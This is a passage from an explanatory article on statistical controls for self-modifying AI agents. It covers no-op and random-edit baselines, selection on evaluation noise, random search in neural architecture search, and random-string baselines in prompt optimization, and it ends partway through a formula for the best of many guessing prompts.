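# Random-search and no-op edit baselines for self-modifying AI agents

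## Self-modification loops and the controls that test them

A self-modifying AI agent changes its own prompts, code or model weights, tests the changed version, and keeps it if it scores better. Most such agents consist of a large language model inside a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Many papers call this a harness. Usually only the scaffold changes, not the model's weights.

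Several of these systems have made large gains on standard benchmarks, but the gains alone don't show why the scores rose. If an experimenter tests enough variants of an agent and keeps the top scorer, the top score rises even when the variants are arbitrary or identical. Random-search and no-op baselines control for this by running the same cycle of editing, testing and selection, but replacing the agent's chosen edits with random edits or edits that change nothing. The experimenter then compares the final scores with those from the agent's own edits.

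### One round of the loop

A self-modification loop is that cycle, repeated. SICA, a coding agent that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, set to work on its own Python code, has edits that are easy to follow. One round goes like this:

1. Pick a parent, the agent that this round will edit. SICA takes the best performer so far from an archive of all its earlier versions.
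2. Hand the parent to an editor, which is whatever proposes the change. In SICA the parent edits itself. Other systems use a separate model, and a control experiment may use a random sampler.
3. Make the edit. SICA's starting agent could change a file only by writing the whole file out again, which was slow and used up tokens. It soon wrote itself a tool that changes a range of lines or applies a diff.
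4. Test the edited agent, the child. SICA's tests included editing files, finding where a piece of code defines a symbol, 50 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 50 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench.
5. Apply the selection rule, the fixed procedure that decides from the test scores which children to keep. SICA ranks agents by a weighted sum: half for the task score, a quarter for low cost and a quarter for speed.
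6. Go back to step 1. SICA did this 15 times, for about $7,000 in model fees.

Self-modification loops differ in how they choose which agent to modify next. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), for instance, picks parent agents at random from an archive, with higher odds for those that score well and have few children.

SICA's accuracy on its SWE-bench subset rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, but unevenly. It was 44% after round 12, 27% after round 13 and 53% after round 14. The subset has only 50 tasks, so if each were a coin flip, a single evaluation would have a standard deviation of 7 points. Chance variation of that size is unlikely to explain the whole rise, but it could explain many of the changes between neighbouring rounds. Robeyns and colleagues also note that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing, which matters a lot when a five-minute limit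 cuts the agent off. The file-editing tool therefore probably helped. It is unclear how much of the remaining improvement came from SICA's judgement about what to edit, because no second run used a less informed editor.

### What can push the score up

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) points out that a rising performance curve fits more than the usual explanation. That explanation is that the editor looked at a failure, worked out what caused it, and made a change that removed the cause.

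It often helps to instruct a language model to reason in steps, follow a fixed answer format, and keep answers short enough not to hit a length limit. A model can write these instructions before seeing any failure, using its general knowledge of what makes a good prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, think a model mostly draws on this general knowledge when it revises a prompt after reading its own errors.

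A self-modifying agent can also improve through arbitrary edits, because some help by accident and a selection rule keeps those. The gains are real, but they don't show that the editor chose its edits well.

Evaluation noise produces apparent gains that aren't real. A language model's output varies between runs, so the same agent can get a different score when retested. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was still above 1.5 points at a sampling temperature of zero, which is supposed to make a model nearly deterministic.

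An edit can also raise accuracy by using more computation per task. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and an edit makes the scaffold ask each question five times and take the majority answer. If the five answers are independent, accuracy rises to 68%. The gain comes from making five times as many model calls, which anyone could do without a self-modification loop.

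An edit can be well targeted at the benchmark but useless for the work the benchmark represents. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) count this separately as overfitting in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. A held-out test, on tasks that neither the editor nor the selection rule has seen, catches some of this overfitting but misses shortcuts that also work on the held-out tasks.

### The controls

Each control takes out one or more of these explanations and leaves as much as possible of the loop alone.

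- Unchanged copies. Every child is the parent again, scored afresh. Any rise in the best score comes from selection acting on evaluation noise.
- Meaning-preserving rewording. A model rephrases the prompt without altering what it asks for. This takes away the aim and the general good advice. Melcer and colleagues ran it next to a variant that told the model to improve the prompt without showing it any results, which puts the advice back and still withholds the feedback.
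- Random edits. The changes come from a stated distribution and no model chooses them. Aim and general knowledge both go, but selection still has real differences to work on.
- Independent sampling. A language model writes many fresh candidates, none informed by earlier ones, and the experimenter keeps the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, use this as a baseline under the name IID random sampling. General knowledge stays in, and learning from previous attempts goes.
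- Mismatched feedback. The editor gets feedback that is wrong or that belongs to another failure. Melcer and colleagues planted false answers. In one of He's experiments the editor saw a different failure from the same category, and the test was whether the original one got fixed anyway.
- Random selection. The editor works as usual, but a lottery decides which children survive. This takes selection out and leaves the edits in.
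- The original agent with equal compute. The unedited agent gets as much computation per task as the child uses. In the version of Ding and colleagues, if the child makes ten times as many model calls, the original runs ten times on each task and a majority vote or similar rule combines the answers.

The equal-compute control is easy to leave out because the extra calls are often made inside the evolved code and don't appear in a results table. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies of scaffold evolution had not compared it with plain repeated attempts given the same feedback and inference budget.

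### The best of twenty identical agents

The gain from selection on noise alone depends partly on how much scores vary between evaluations. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks, the number it solves has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so its score on one evaluation is 50%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points.

If this agent goes through a loop whose editor does nothing, its twenty children are all exact copies. The loop evaluates each child once and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a bit over 9 points, so the winner's score should be about 59%.

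That 59% is an in-loop score, meaning the score used to select the winner. A fresh score comes from testing the winner again in an evaluation that played no part in selecting it. The expected fresh score is 50%, because the winner is the same agent as the parent and the other nineteen.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes an observed score as the agent's true quality plus noise that averages zero. This holds for an agent picked beforehand, but not for one selected for its high score, because luck contributed to that score. With 5 copies of an agent, the expected best score is about 56%, and with 100 it is between 62% and 63%. A longer search therefore produces a larger measured improvement even if none of the agents it tries is better than the original.

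Something similar happens in real loops. Zeng and colleagues re-scored every agent version from sixteen runs of two published methods on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, testing each version eight times per task. The agents had gained 6.9 to 9.0 points on the in-loop scores, but on the fresh scores the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 3.2. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) let small language models revise their own prompts in a setting with no large improvement to find, and tested them on the same 40 questions each time. The usual rule of keeping any edit that raises the score let through 13 to 21 worthless edits per run.

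The size of the effect depends on how many tasks are really in doubt. A task with success probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number solved. That is 0.25 at p = 0.5, and zero when the agent always solves the task or never does. Agents that all average 50% can therefore differ a great deal in how noisy they are:

| Makeup of the 100 tasks | Standard deviation of one score | Expected best of 20 copies |
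|---|---|---|
| 100 coin flips | 5.0 points | 59% |
| 25 always solved, 25 never solved, 50 coin flips | 3.5 points | 57% |
| 40 always solved, 40 never solved, 20 coin flips | 2.2 points | 54% |
| 50 always solved, 50 never solved | 0 | 50% |

The coin-flip agent thus has the noisiest score of any agent with the same average, and a real benchmark will usually be less noisy than the formula for 100 coin flips suggests. Zeng and colleagues measured standard deviations between 1.0 and 3.7 points on three agent benchmarks and up to 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. Stronger models had less noise mainly where they solved nearly every task, which leaves little for an edit to improve.

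The bottom row of the table doesn't show another kind of uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from running the same questions again, from data noise, which comes from the random choice of questions. Suppose an agent is right on half of all the questions that a test could draw from, and always gives the same answers. It has no prediction noise, but its score on a new draw of 100 questions would still have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Re-scoring unchanged copies on the same tasks can't measure data noise, which is one more reason to have held-out tasks.

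Some gains remain when an edited agent is scored afresh. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent found and confirmed an edit to itself on practice tasks. The edited and unedited versions then ran on tasks outside the practice set, with the same 48 new random seeds per task. The edited agent completed 45.2% and the unedited one 41.6%, a difference of 3.6 points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2. The improvement is real, but smaller than many gains reported from scores inside the loop.

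### Keeping selection identical

A control is informative only if its edits go through the same selection process as the informed editor's, with the same test tasks, acceptance rule, final test and number of candidates.

The number of candidates matters because the expected best score grows with it. An informed editor with 100 tries will beat a random one with 20 on in-loop score even if neither changes anything. The comparison also needs a rule for edits that don't yield a working agent. Gideoni and colleagues let independent sampling evaluate 50 scaffolds, not counting those that failed to compile. In the second of He's studies, a failed edit counted as the parent unchanged. The two rules can favour different editors. Not counting failures helps whichever editor produces more of them, and random edits to code will tend to have low viability (the share of edits that yield a working agent).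 It matters most that both sides of the comparison follow the same rule.

The test tasks have to match because some sets are noisier than others, as the table shows, and because some leave more room for improvement.

The acceptance rule affects how many edits a loop accepts, even when the edits change nothing. Suppose the loop tests twenty no-op copies of the coin-flip agent, one after another. If it re-scores the parent each time and accepts any child that does better, it will accept about nine. If it compares each child with the best score on record, it will accept two or three, because each lucky high score becomes the one that later copies must beat. A count of accepted edits therefore means little unless the acceptance rule is also known.

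The final test should give both winning agents the same tasks and the same number of fresh evaluations. Where the environment allows it, sharing random seeds, as in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, also helps because both agents then face the same starting conditions.

### Why a random edit is not a no-op

No-op and random edits measure different things, though people sometimes use the two baselines interchangeably. A no-op edit leaves the agent's true quality unchanged, so it shows how much apparent gain the selection rule can produce from noise. A random edit changes the agent, usually slightly and in no particular direction, and shows how much real gain the same rule can find without the editor.

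Suppose random edits change the coin-flip agent's true success rate by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and evaluation noise still has a standard deviation of 5 points. The children's observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 5²) = 5.8 points, and the best of 20 scores about 61% in the loop. Roughly a quarter of its lead over the original agent, 3² / (3² + 5²), is true improvement and the rest is luck, so a fresh evaluation gives a score near 53%.

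The difference grows if the loop continues. A second round of random edits starts from an agent that is about 3 points better than the original, and further rounds can build on that. Ten rounds of 20 no-op copies amount to 200 evaluations of one agent. The highest score will be around 64%, but the agent will still score 50% on a fresh evaluation. In He's simulations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits with no average effect are enough to produce a rising score.

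The average effect of random edits doesn't have to be zero. If a typical edit lowers the agent's score by 5 points, the best of 20 still looks like an improvement in the loop, scoring about 56%, but its true quality is about 48%, worse than the parent's. The result therefore depends on the distribution of random edits, and is hard to interpret unless the experimenter states that distribution.

When a measured difference is partly noise and partly real, it often shrinks on new trials without disappearing. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) re-analyses SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without written skill files. Where the files seemed to do harm, the average loss was 56.2 points on the trials used to pick those cases but 9.9 points on held-out trials, so most of the apparent harm was luck and some was real.

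Some edits fall between an exact copy and a change in meaning. In one of He's experiments, ten variants of an instruction text differed only in whitespace. Repeating an identical prompt in that set-up gave the same result on 178 of 180 questions. Yet the whitespace variants moved the score on 240 held-out questions by between −1.7 and +4.2 points for Phi-4-mini, and by between −0.4 and +1.7 points for Qwen3-4B. An edit that means nothing to a reader can still change the agent's behaviour in a way that mostly persists on re-testing. Selection can then act on that difference, which would not exist with an exact copy. The same caution applies to rewording that preserves meaning.

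Comparing editors also involves a source of variation that is absent when comparing two finished agents. Independent runs of the same method produce agents that differ in true quality, and Zeng and colleagues call this spread run-to-run variance. Re-testing a single winner many times removes its evaluation noise but does not reduce run-to-run variance, so a random editor and an informed one each need several complete runs.

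Suppose an informed editor's winners average a fresh score of 53% on the coin-flip tasks over enough runs. The agent did improve, since unchanged copies would have stayed at 50%. But the random edits in the example above also reached 53%, so there is no sign that choosing the edits helped.

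## Random search in neural architecture search and automated tuning

Before anyone built self-modifying language-model agents, researchers spent several years automating neural network design with a similar loop of proposing designs, training and testing them, and keeping the best. Scores kept improving, and researchers credited the search algorithms. In 2019 three groups replaced those algorithms with random choice, and much of the apparent advantage disappeared. The result has exceptions, which matter as much for agents as the result itself.

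### Random search for hyperparameters

A neural network's hyperparameters are the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as its size or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Around 2010, people usually chose them through a mix of hand-tuning and grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, instead drew every setting at random from a range. On eight image-classification datasets, random searches of 8 trials did as well as or better than grids that averaged 100 trials.

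Random search beat grid search because only a few hyperparameters matter on any one dataset. Suppose a network has two hyperparameters and only the learning rate matters. In nine trials, a 3-by-3 grid tests only three learning rates, while random search tests nine. In a problem with seven hyperparameters, Bergstra and Bengio estimated that between one and four mattered. The important ones differed between datasets, so nobody could have designed the right grid in advance.

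They also give the probability that *T* random trials hit at least one good setting as 1 − (1 − *v/V*)^*T*, where *v/V* is the fraction of the search space that good settings fill. A 95% chance takes 59 trials when 5% of the space is good and 299 when 1% is good. The formula doesn't include the number of hyperparameters, so for a given number of trials, the probability depends only on how common good settings are.

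Random search was less successful against expert tuning than against grid search alone. Bergstra and Bengio tested it on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, with 32 hyperparameters to tune. It tied with a careful mix of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets, won on one and lost on two. They proposed random search as the natural baseline for any method that learns from its earlier trials.

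Because random trials are independent, an experimenter can regroup 256 of them into 32 experiments of 8 and see how much the best result varies between experiments. A chain of edits to an agent can't be regrouped this way, because each edit depends on the ones before it.

### Architecture search and the random arms

Neural architecture search (NAS) extends automated tuning from numerical settings to the structure of the network. A NAS method has a search space (the networks it can propose), a search strategy (how it chooses the next one) and an evaluation procedure (how it scores them). The editor in a self-modification loop corresponds to the search strategy.

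The search spaces are large but heavily constrained. In one standard space for language models, the program designs a cell of eight nodes. Each node takes its input from one earlier node and applies one of four functions, which allows 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion, cells. People had already designed the rest of the network and its training procedure.

Evaluation took most of the compute in the first NAS methods because they trained every candidate fully, which required thousands of GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day). Early stopping saves time by training candidates briefly and dropping the weak ones. Weight sharing saves much more by training a single set of weights for all candidates and scoring each candidate with the weights it inherits.

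Earlier papers had compared their methods with random search, but barely. The ENAS paper, which introduced a widely used weight-sharing method, tested one random architecture. The paper on DARTS, a leading method that chooses operations by gradient descent, tested 8 on one benchmark and 24 on another. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computation as DARTS, in two versions:

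- Random search with early stopping, using an algorithm called ASHA. Every random architecture trains for one epoch (one pass through the data). The top quarter get four times as much training, then the top quarter of those, up to 300 epochs. ASHA got through over 300 architectures on one benchmark and over 700 on the other.
- Random search with weight sharing. Each small batch of training data updates the shared weights through a randomly chosen architecture. The program then scores thousands of random architectures with those weights and retrains the best one from scratch. It does this four times and keeps the best of the four.

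The benchmarks were Penn Treebank, where a model predicts the next word of a text, and CIFAR-10, where it sorts small images into ten classes. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Penn Treebank, test perplexity | CIFAR-10, average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
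| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5, then 56.5 in a second run | 2.85%, or 2.92% over six runs |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

On text, DARTS beat the old random-search baseline by 3.7 points of perplexity, but it beat random search with early stopping by only 0.7. Random search with weight sharing beat DARTS in one run and lost to it in the other. On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, DARTS led the old baseline by 0.53 percentage points, random search with early stopping by 0.27, and the six-run average for random search with weight sharing by 0.16.

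With DARTS's training settings, random search with weight sharing averaged 3.45% error over four trials on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar reduced this to 3.03% by enlarging the network, training longer and scoring five times as many architectures, so this baseline was tuned, as were the methods it was compared with. Random search with early stopping is the cleaner control because it ran on near-default settings.

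They also checked twelve NAS papers from leading conferences and found that none was exactly reproducible. Six had released the code for their search, and none had released the random seeds. Ten reported only their best architecture, presumably from one run. A single run can be misleading, since the two Penn Treebank runs in the table used the same method and differ by a full point of perplexity. Short training can also rank architectures wrongly. Of four architectures that DARTS produced for CIFAR-10, the best after 100 epochs was the worst after 600.

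Li and Talwalkar suggested reporting how many times more computation random search needs to reach the same score as a new method. This measure would suit agent papers well, which usually compare the new method with the unedited agent.

### Against a single random draw

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random search, which tries many architectures and keeps the best, from random sampling, which draws one and returns it untested. Random sampling is the stricter control because it also removes selection, so a method that only matches it has gained nothing from its search.

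*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison over ten seeds. On Penn Treebank, the random cells averaged a validation perplexity of 60.1, against 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO, a method that predicts how well architectures will perform. The best single cell was random. On CIFAR-10, the three methods averaged between 96.6% and 96.9% accuracy, and the random architectures averaged 96.4%. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling. That is a little too strong, because in their own CIFAR-10 tests ENAS and NAO beat random sampling with p-values of 0.01 or less, though by under half a percentage point.

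Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, widened the test to eight methods and five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight architectures it had found and eight sampled at random from the same search space, all with the same training code. They measured relative improvement, 100 × (method's accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy. It was negative in 13 of the 40 method-dataset combinations and averaged 0.14% across all 40. Only PDARTS beat random sampling on all five datasets.

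### Why random choice did so well

Random search does well here largely because of the search space. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, so nearly all of the space was good in the sense of Bergstra and Bengio's formula. When the group swapped in a deliberately poor set of operations, the average changed by only 0.18 points, because most of the accuracy came from the hand-designed structure around the cell. The small differences between architectures were also partly due to training luck. Retraining 32 random architectures with another seed changed accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reorder the ranking heavily.

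Training tricks mattered more than architecture. On CIFAR-10, switching from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate improved the accuracy of the same kind of random architecture by over 3 points, while the largest gain of any search method over random sampling was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result. If a paper introduced a new search strategy along with a better recipe, gains from the recipe could easily be mistaken for gains from the strategy.

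Agents have equivalents of both. People choose the language model inside the scaffold, the starting tools and the time limit before the loop begins, and all three affect the score.

The search methods also learned from shared-weight scores, which were close to noise. Yu and colleagues shrank the language-model space to 32 cells and trained each one ten times to get the true ranking. They compared it with the ranking from shared weights using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was −0.004 in this space and 0.195 in a larger space of image networks. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) likewise found that shared-weight rankings correlate with the true ones but remain far from them.

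### When the scores are accurate

Tabular benchmarks can be used to test whether the search strategies were bad or just had poor information to work with. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, defines them as benchmarks with precomputed results for every architecture in the space, so a search can look up a score without training anything. NAS-Bench-101, the first of them, covers 423,624 image networks in its largest space. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers 15,625.

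Yu and colleagues first ran the methods with weight sharing on NAS-Bench-101. The best architecture from ten runs of NAO ranked 19,552nd, so a random draw would beat it 4.6% of the time, and the chance that none of ten random draws would beat it is 0.954¹⁰, or 62%. For ENAS, that chance was 7%. When they replaced the shared-weight scores with the true scores from the benchmark's table and kept the search strategies the same, the chance rose to 92% for NAO and 90% for ENAS.

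The same search strategy can lose to random choice or beat it easily, depending on the quality of its scores. For people who build agents, this is probably the most useful result. Agent benchmarks often have evaluation noise of several points, so a tie between an informed editor and a random one may be due as much to the benchmark as to the informed editor.

Simpler strategies also beat random search when scores are accurate. Regularized evolution keeps a population of architectures, makes a random change to a good one and retires the oldest. *Accuracy Prediction with Non-neural Model for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that its own method needed 22 times fewer samples than random search to find the best network in NAS-Bench-101, and 8 times fewer than regularized evolution, which implies that evolution needed a little over a third as many samples as random search. Local search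 also does well. It tries architectures one change away from the current best and moves when it finds a better one. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that it outperformed many leading NAS methods on three benchmarks, and *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) independently found it to be a strong baseline. Local search becomes less effective as training gets noisier, because it runs into more dead ends.

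Regularized evolution mutates at random and local search tries the neighbours, so neither uses any insight into what to change. They beat random search because they build on what already works. A self-modification loop that edits its best agent so far has the same advantage, however the edits are chosen. If an agent's own edits beat a set of independently drawn scaffolds, the reason may be this accumulation rather than the choice of edits. Comparing the agent's edits with random edits to the same parents, under the same selection rule, would separate the two explanations.

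### Language models as proposers

Unlike the NAS methods of 2019, a language model has knowledge of machine learning from its training data. Three studies from 2026 test how much this knowledge helps.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods using autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's program in which a language model repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model to improve it. Each method ran three times with different seeds, with 24 hours of training per run and five minutes per trial. Most methods could change only 14 settings, while one could edit the code freely. The score is validation bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better.

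| Method | What it can change | Best score (mean of 3 runs) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration | | 0.991 | |
| Language model picks settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, a language model inside Bayesian optimization (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Language model edits code (Qwen3.5-27B) | all training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
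| CMA-ES, an evolution strategy | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Language model edits code (Claude Opus 4.6) | all training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE, a statistical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur, CMA-ES plus a language model (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| Centaur (Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

These results partly resemble those from 2019. When the language model could only pick settings, it did worse than random search. It stayed close to the starting configuration, with an average step between trials about a twenty-fifth the size of random search's. Classical methods did much better than random search, though, which achieved only about a quarter of TPE's improvement over the starting configuration. The search space was wider and less forgiving than that of DARTS. Over half of the random trials crashed for lack of memory, while TPE and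 CMA-ES learned which regions to avoid. Random search is a weak baseline where working configurations are rare, and working edits may well be rare among random changes to an agent's code.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the best classical methods without closing it. With Opus 4.6, the gap to TPE was 0.0002 and the standard deviations over three runs were 0.0027 and 0.0019, so the result is better described as a tie. It also covers only one task and models from early 2026, and newer models might do better. More importantly, the experiment had no baseline that made random code edits. The code-editing agent beat random search over 14 settings, but it also searched a far larger space, so the experiment can't show whether the agent's choices or the larger space led to the better result.

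Centaur's advantage over CMA-ES may also come from random variation rather than the language model's knowledge. CMA-ES proposes every trial, and on 30% of them a language model sees the proposal and can override it. The combination did better than CMA-ES alone, and its results varied less between runs. Ferreira and colleagues credit the model's domain knowledge and give an example in which it picked a memory-saving attention pattern. But a model with 0.8 billion parameters helped as much as one with 27 billion, and in the run they examined closely, the language model made 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements. None of the nine methods tests whether occasional random jumps would also have helped CMA-ES. The much better score with Opus 4.6 is the strongest evidence that the quality of the suggestions matters.

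### A head start from the default

A language model can also look good because it has a better starting point. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, compared a language-model adviser with classical methods on eight tabular datasets, with five seeds each. After one evaluation, the adviser had 88.7% accuracy in cross-validation (repeated testing on held-back parts of the training data), while random search had 83.7%. The five-point gap seemed to come from the model's prior knowledge.

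Like earlier systems of this type, the adviser scored a fixed default configuration before its first call to the language model, so the model had no effect on the first score. That score was practically identical for seven different models.

Rodrigues and colleagues then gave random search the same default. The adviser led by 0.20 points after two evaluations, had no lead after five, and was 0.37 points behind after twelve. Over the twelve evaluations, the adviser improved on the default by 0.40 points in cross-validation, but some gain was almost guaranteed because a best-so-far score can't fall. On held-out test data, its score changed by −0.01 points.

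On most of the datasets there was little to gain, and all methods ended up within about a point of each other. On a dataset of vehicle shapes, however, random search beat the adviser by 9 points on test data. The adviser kept proposing sensible configurations close to the default, and it did no better after 40 evaluations than after 12. This illustrates the 2019 lesson, since the whole head start came from something that people had put in beforehand. For self-modifying agents, the random editor should therefore start from the same agent, with the same tools and instructions.

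### More than tuning numbers?

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) argues that agents do more than tune hyperparameters. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. They could choose among pretrained vision models, ways of combining video frames, loss functions and training settings. Architecture accounted for 94% of the variance in performance and hyperparameters for 6%. On a second dataset, architecture accounted for 75%.

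Those percentages reflect the search space more than the agents. One pretrained model, V-JEPA 2, was far better than the other five options, and all of the top 100 experiments used it. By Bergstra and Bengio's formula, a random search over six options has a 95% chance of trying the best one within 17 draws. When Li ran a random search from scratch, its best results all used V-JEPA 2 as well.

The direct comparison is more favourable to the agents. After 50 experiments, they had reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for the fresh random search. Unlike the tabular study, this suggests that the model's proposals were better than random ones. But the count of 50 starts after the last of several bug fixes, when the agents could already draw on thousands of earlier results, while random search began with none. The paper's headline best of 0.9245 is also hard to reconcile with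 scores of 0.985 and above.

Li also shuffled the agents' experiments into a random order, which reached 0.988 after 50 experiments. The agents may still have learned, because if their later proposals were better, shuffling would move some of them earlier. A fairer test would give random search the same history to start from, for instance by letting it vary the best configurations found so far.

### From architectures to an agent's own code

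In NAS, an experimenter can make a random choice by picking each connection and operation with equal probability, and the resulting network will train. An agent's code has no such natural distribution. Random changes to characters would almost always break it, while a language model asked for an arbitrary change will tend to make a sensible one, which brings the model's knowledge back into the baseline. The experimenter has to choose something in between, such as randomly switching listed components on and off. Gideoni and colleagues found that the search space was decisive in program search, as it is in NAS.

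The other difference, which favours the agent, is that by editing itself it might become a better editor, whereas DARTS doesn't become a better search algorithm when it finds a better network. This effect wouldn't show in a single round, because both arms start from the same parent. It could only appear as a gap between the arms that widens over many rounds.

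## Prompt optimization with random strings, rewording and wrong answers

Random changes to an agent's code nearly always break it, but a randomly edited prompt still gives a working system, if perhaps a poor one, because a language model accepts any text as input. Prompts are therefore the easiest part of a scaffold to test against random edits, and researchers had started doing so by 2023.

### Random separators

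Several prompt optimizers from around 2023 had a language model suggest new wordings and kept whichever scored best. OPRO, for example, gives the model earlier prompts with their scores and has it try to write a better one. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) kept the selection step but replaced the model's suggestions with random strings.

They worked on separators, the short text between a question and its answer. In "This is a good movie. Answer: positive", the separator is "Answer:". They generated new ones in three ways:

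- Random vocabulary. A program draws tokens (words or pieces of words) at random from the model's vocabulary, which gives strings like "GAME paced".
- Sampling without context. A language model writes something from an empty input. The result is readable but has nothing to do with the task, such as "In December, I".
- Sampling with context. The language model first sees three labelled examples of the task. It never sees how earlier separators scored.

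For each method, Lu and colleagues scored 160 separators on 64 labelled examples and evaluated the best one on a separate test set. OPRO generated its 160 in 40 rounds of four. They also added a version of OPRO without its written instructions, in which the model sees only task examples and earlier strings with their scores.

The table averages test accuracy over nine text-classification tasks and six open-weight models, from GPT-2 Large to Llama 2, with five seeds each.

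| Separator | Tries | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 1 | 56.6% |
| Random string | 1 | 58.0% |
| "Answer:" | 1 | 63.0% |
| Random vocabulary | best of 160 | 69.4% |
| Sampled without context | best of 160 | 69.9% |
| OPRO | best of 160 | 69.9% |
| Sampled with context | best of 160 | 70.7% |
| OPRO without instructions | best of 160 | 71.0% |

Selection raised the score of random strings from 58.0% to 69.4%. Using a language model to write the candidates added at most another 1.6 points, and showing the model earlier scores made little difference.

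Lu and colleagues stress that random separators beat the human one, by a relative 10% or so for random vocabulary. That comparison is uneven, because they tried one human separator and 160 random ones. A single random string did worse than "Answer:". The comparison with OPRO is much fairer, since both methods had the same number of candidates and the same selection rule.

One optimizer, EvoPrompt, which has a language model mutate and recombine prompts, did beat both baselines. On seven tasks with an instruction-tuned LLaMA, its better variant averaged 77.1%, compared with 73.7% for random vocabulary and 76.0% for sampling with context.

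Random strings did well because good separators were common. On AGNews, where the model sorts news stories by topic, a random separator beat "Answer:" about 40% of the time, averaged over four models and the three ways of sampling. Even at the lowest rate, 14%, Bergstra and Bengio's formula gives a 99% chance of finding a separator better than "Answer:" within about 30 draws. In one AGNews search, OPRO settled on "The new text is the following:" and sampling without context settled on a phrase starting "Home Business New". Both scored 92.2% on the 64 examples.

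The winning strings were also task-specific. With GPT-2 XL, the best random string for classifying questions scored 57.8% on film reviews, where "Answer:" scored 81.2%. The gains were largest for the weakest models. Random vocabulary improved on "Answer:" by 11.8 points for GPT-2 Large but by only 1.3 for Mistral 7B Instruct, so nonsense strings would probably help a current agent much less. The size of the selection effect is still relevant, because agents go through the same kind of selection.

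### The best of many guessers

Choosing the best of many prompts produces a good in-loop score even when none of them works. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) calculates the score to expect from that choice if the model is just guessing.

Suppose a test has *n* questions with *m* options each. A guesser gets each question right with probability *p* = 1/*m*, so its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The chance of getting at most *k* right is

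F(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from 0 to *k*.

Now take *t* independent guessers. The best of them gets at most *k* right only if all of them do, which has probability F(*k*)^*t*. The chance that the best gets exactly *k* right is therefore F(*k*)^*t* − F(*k* − 1)^*t*, and its expected accuracy is

(1/*n*) Σ *k* [F(*k*)^*t* − F(*k* − 1)^*t*], summed over *k* from 0 to *n*.

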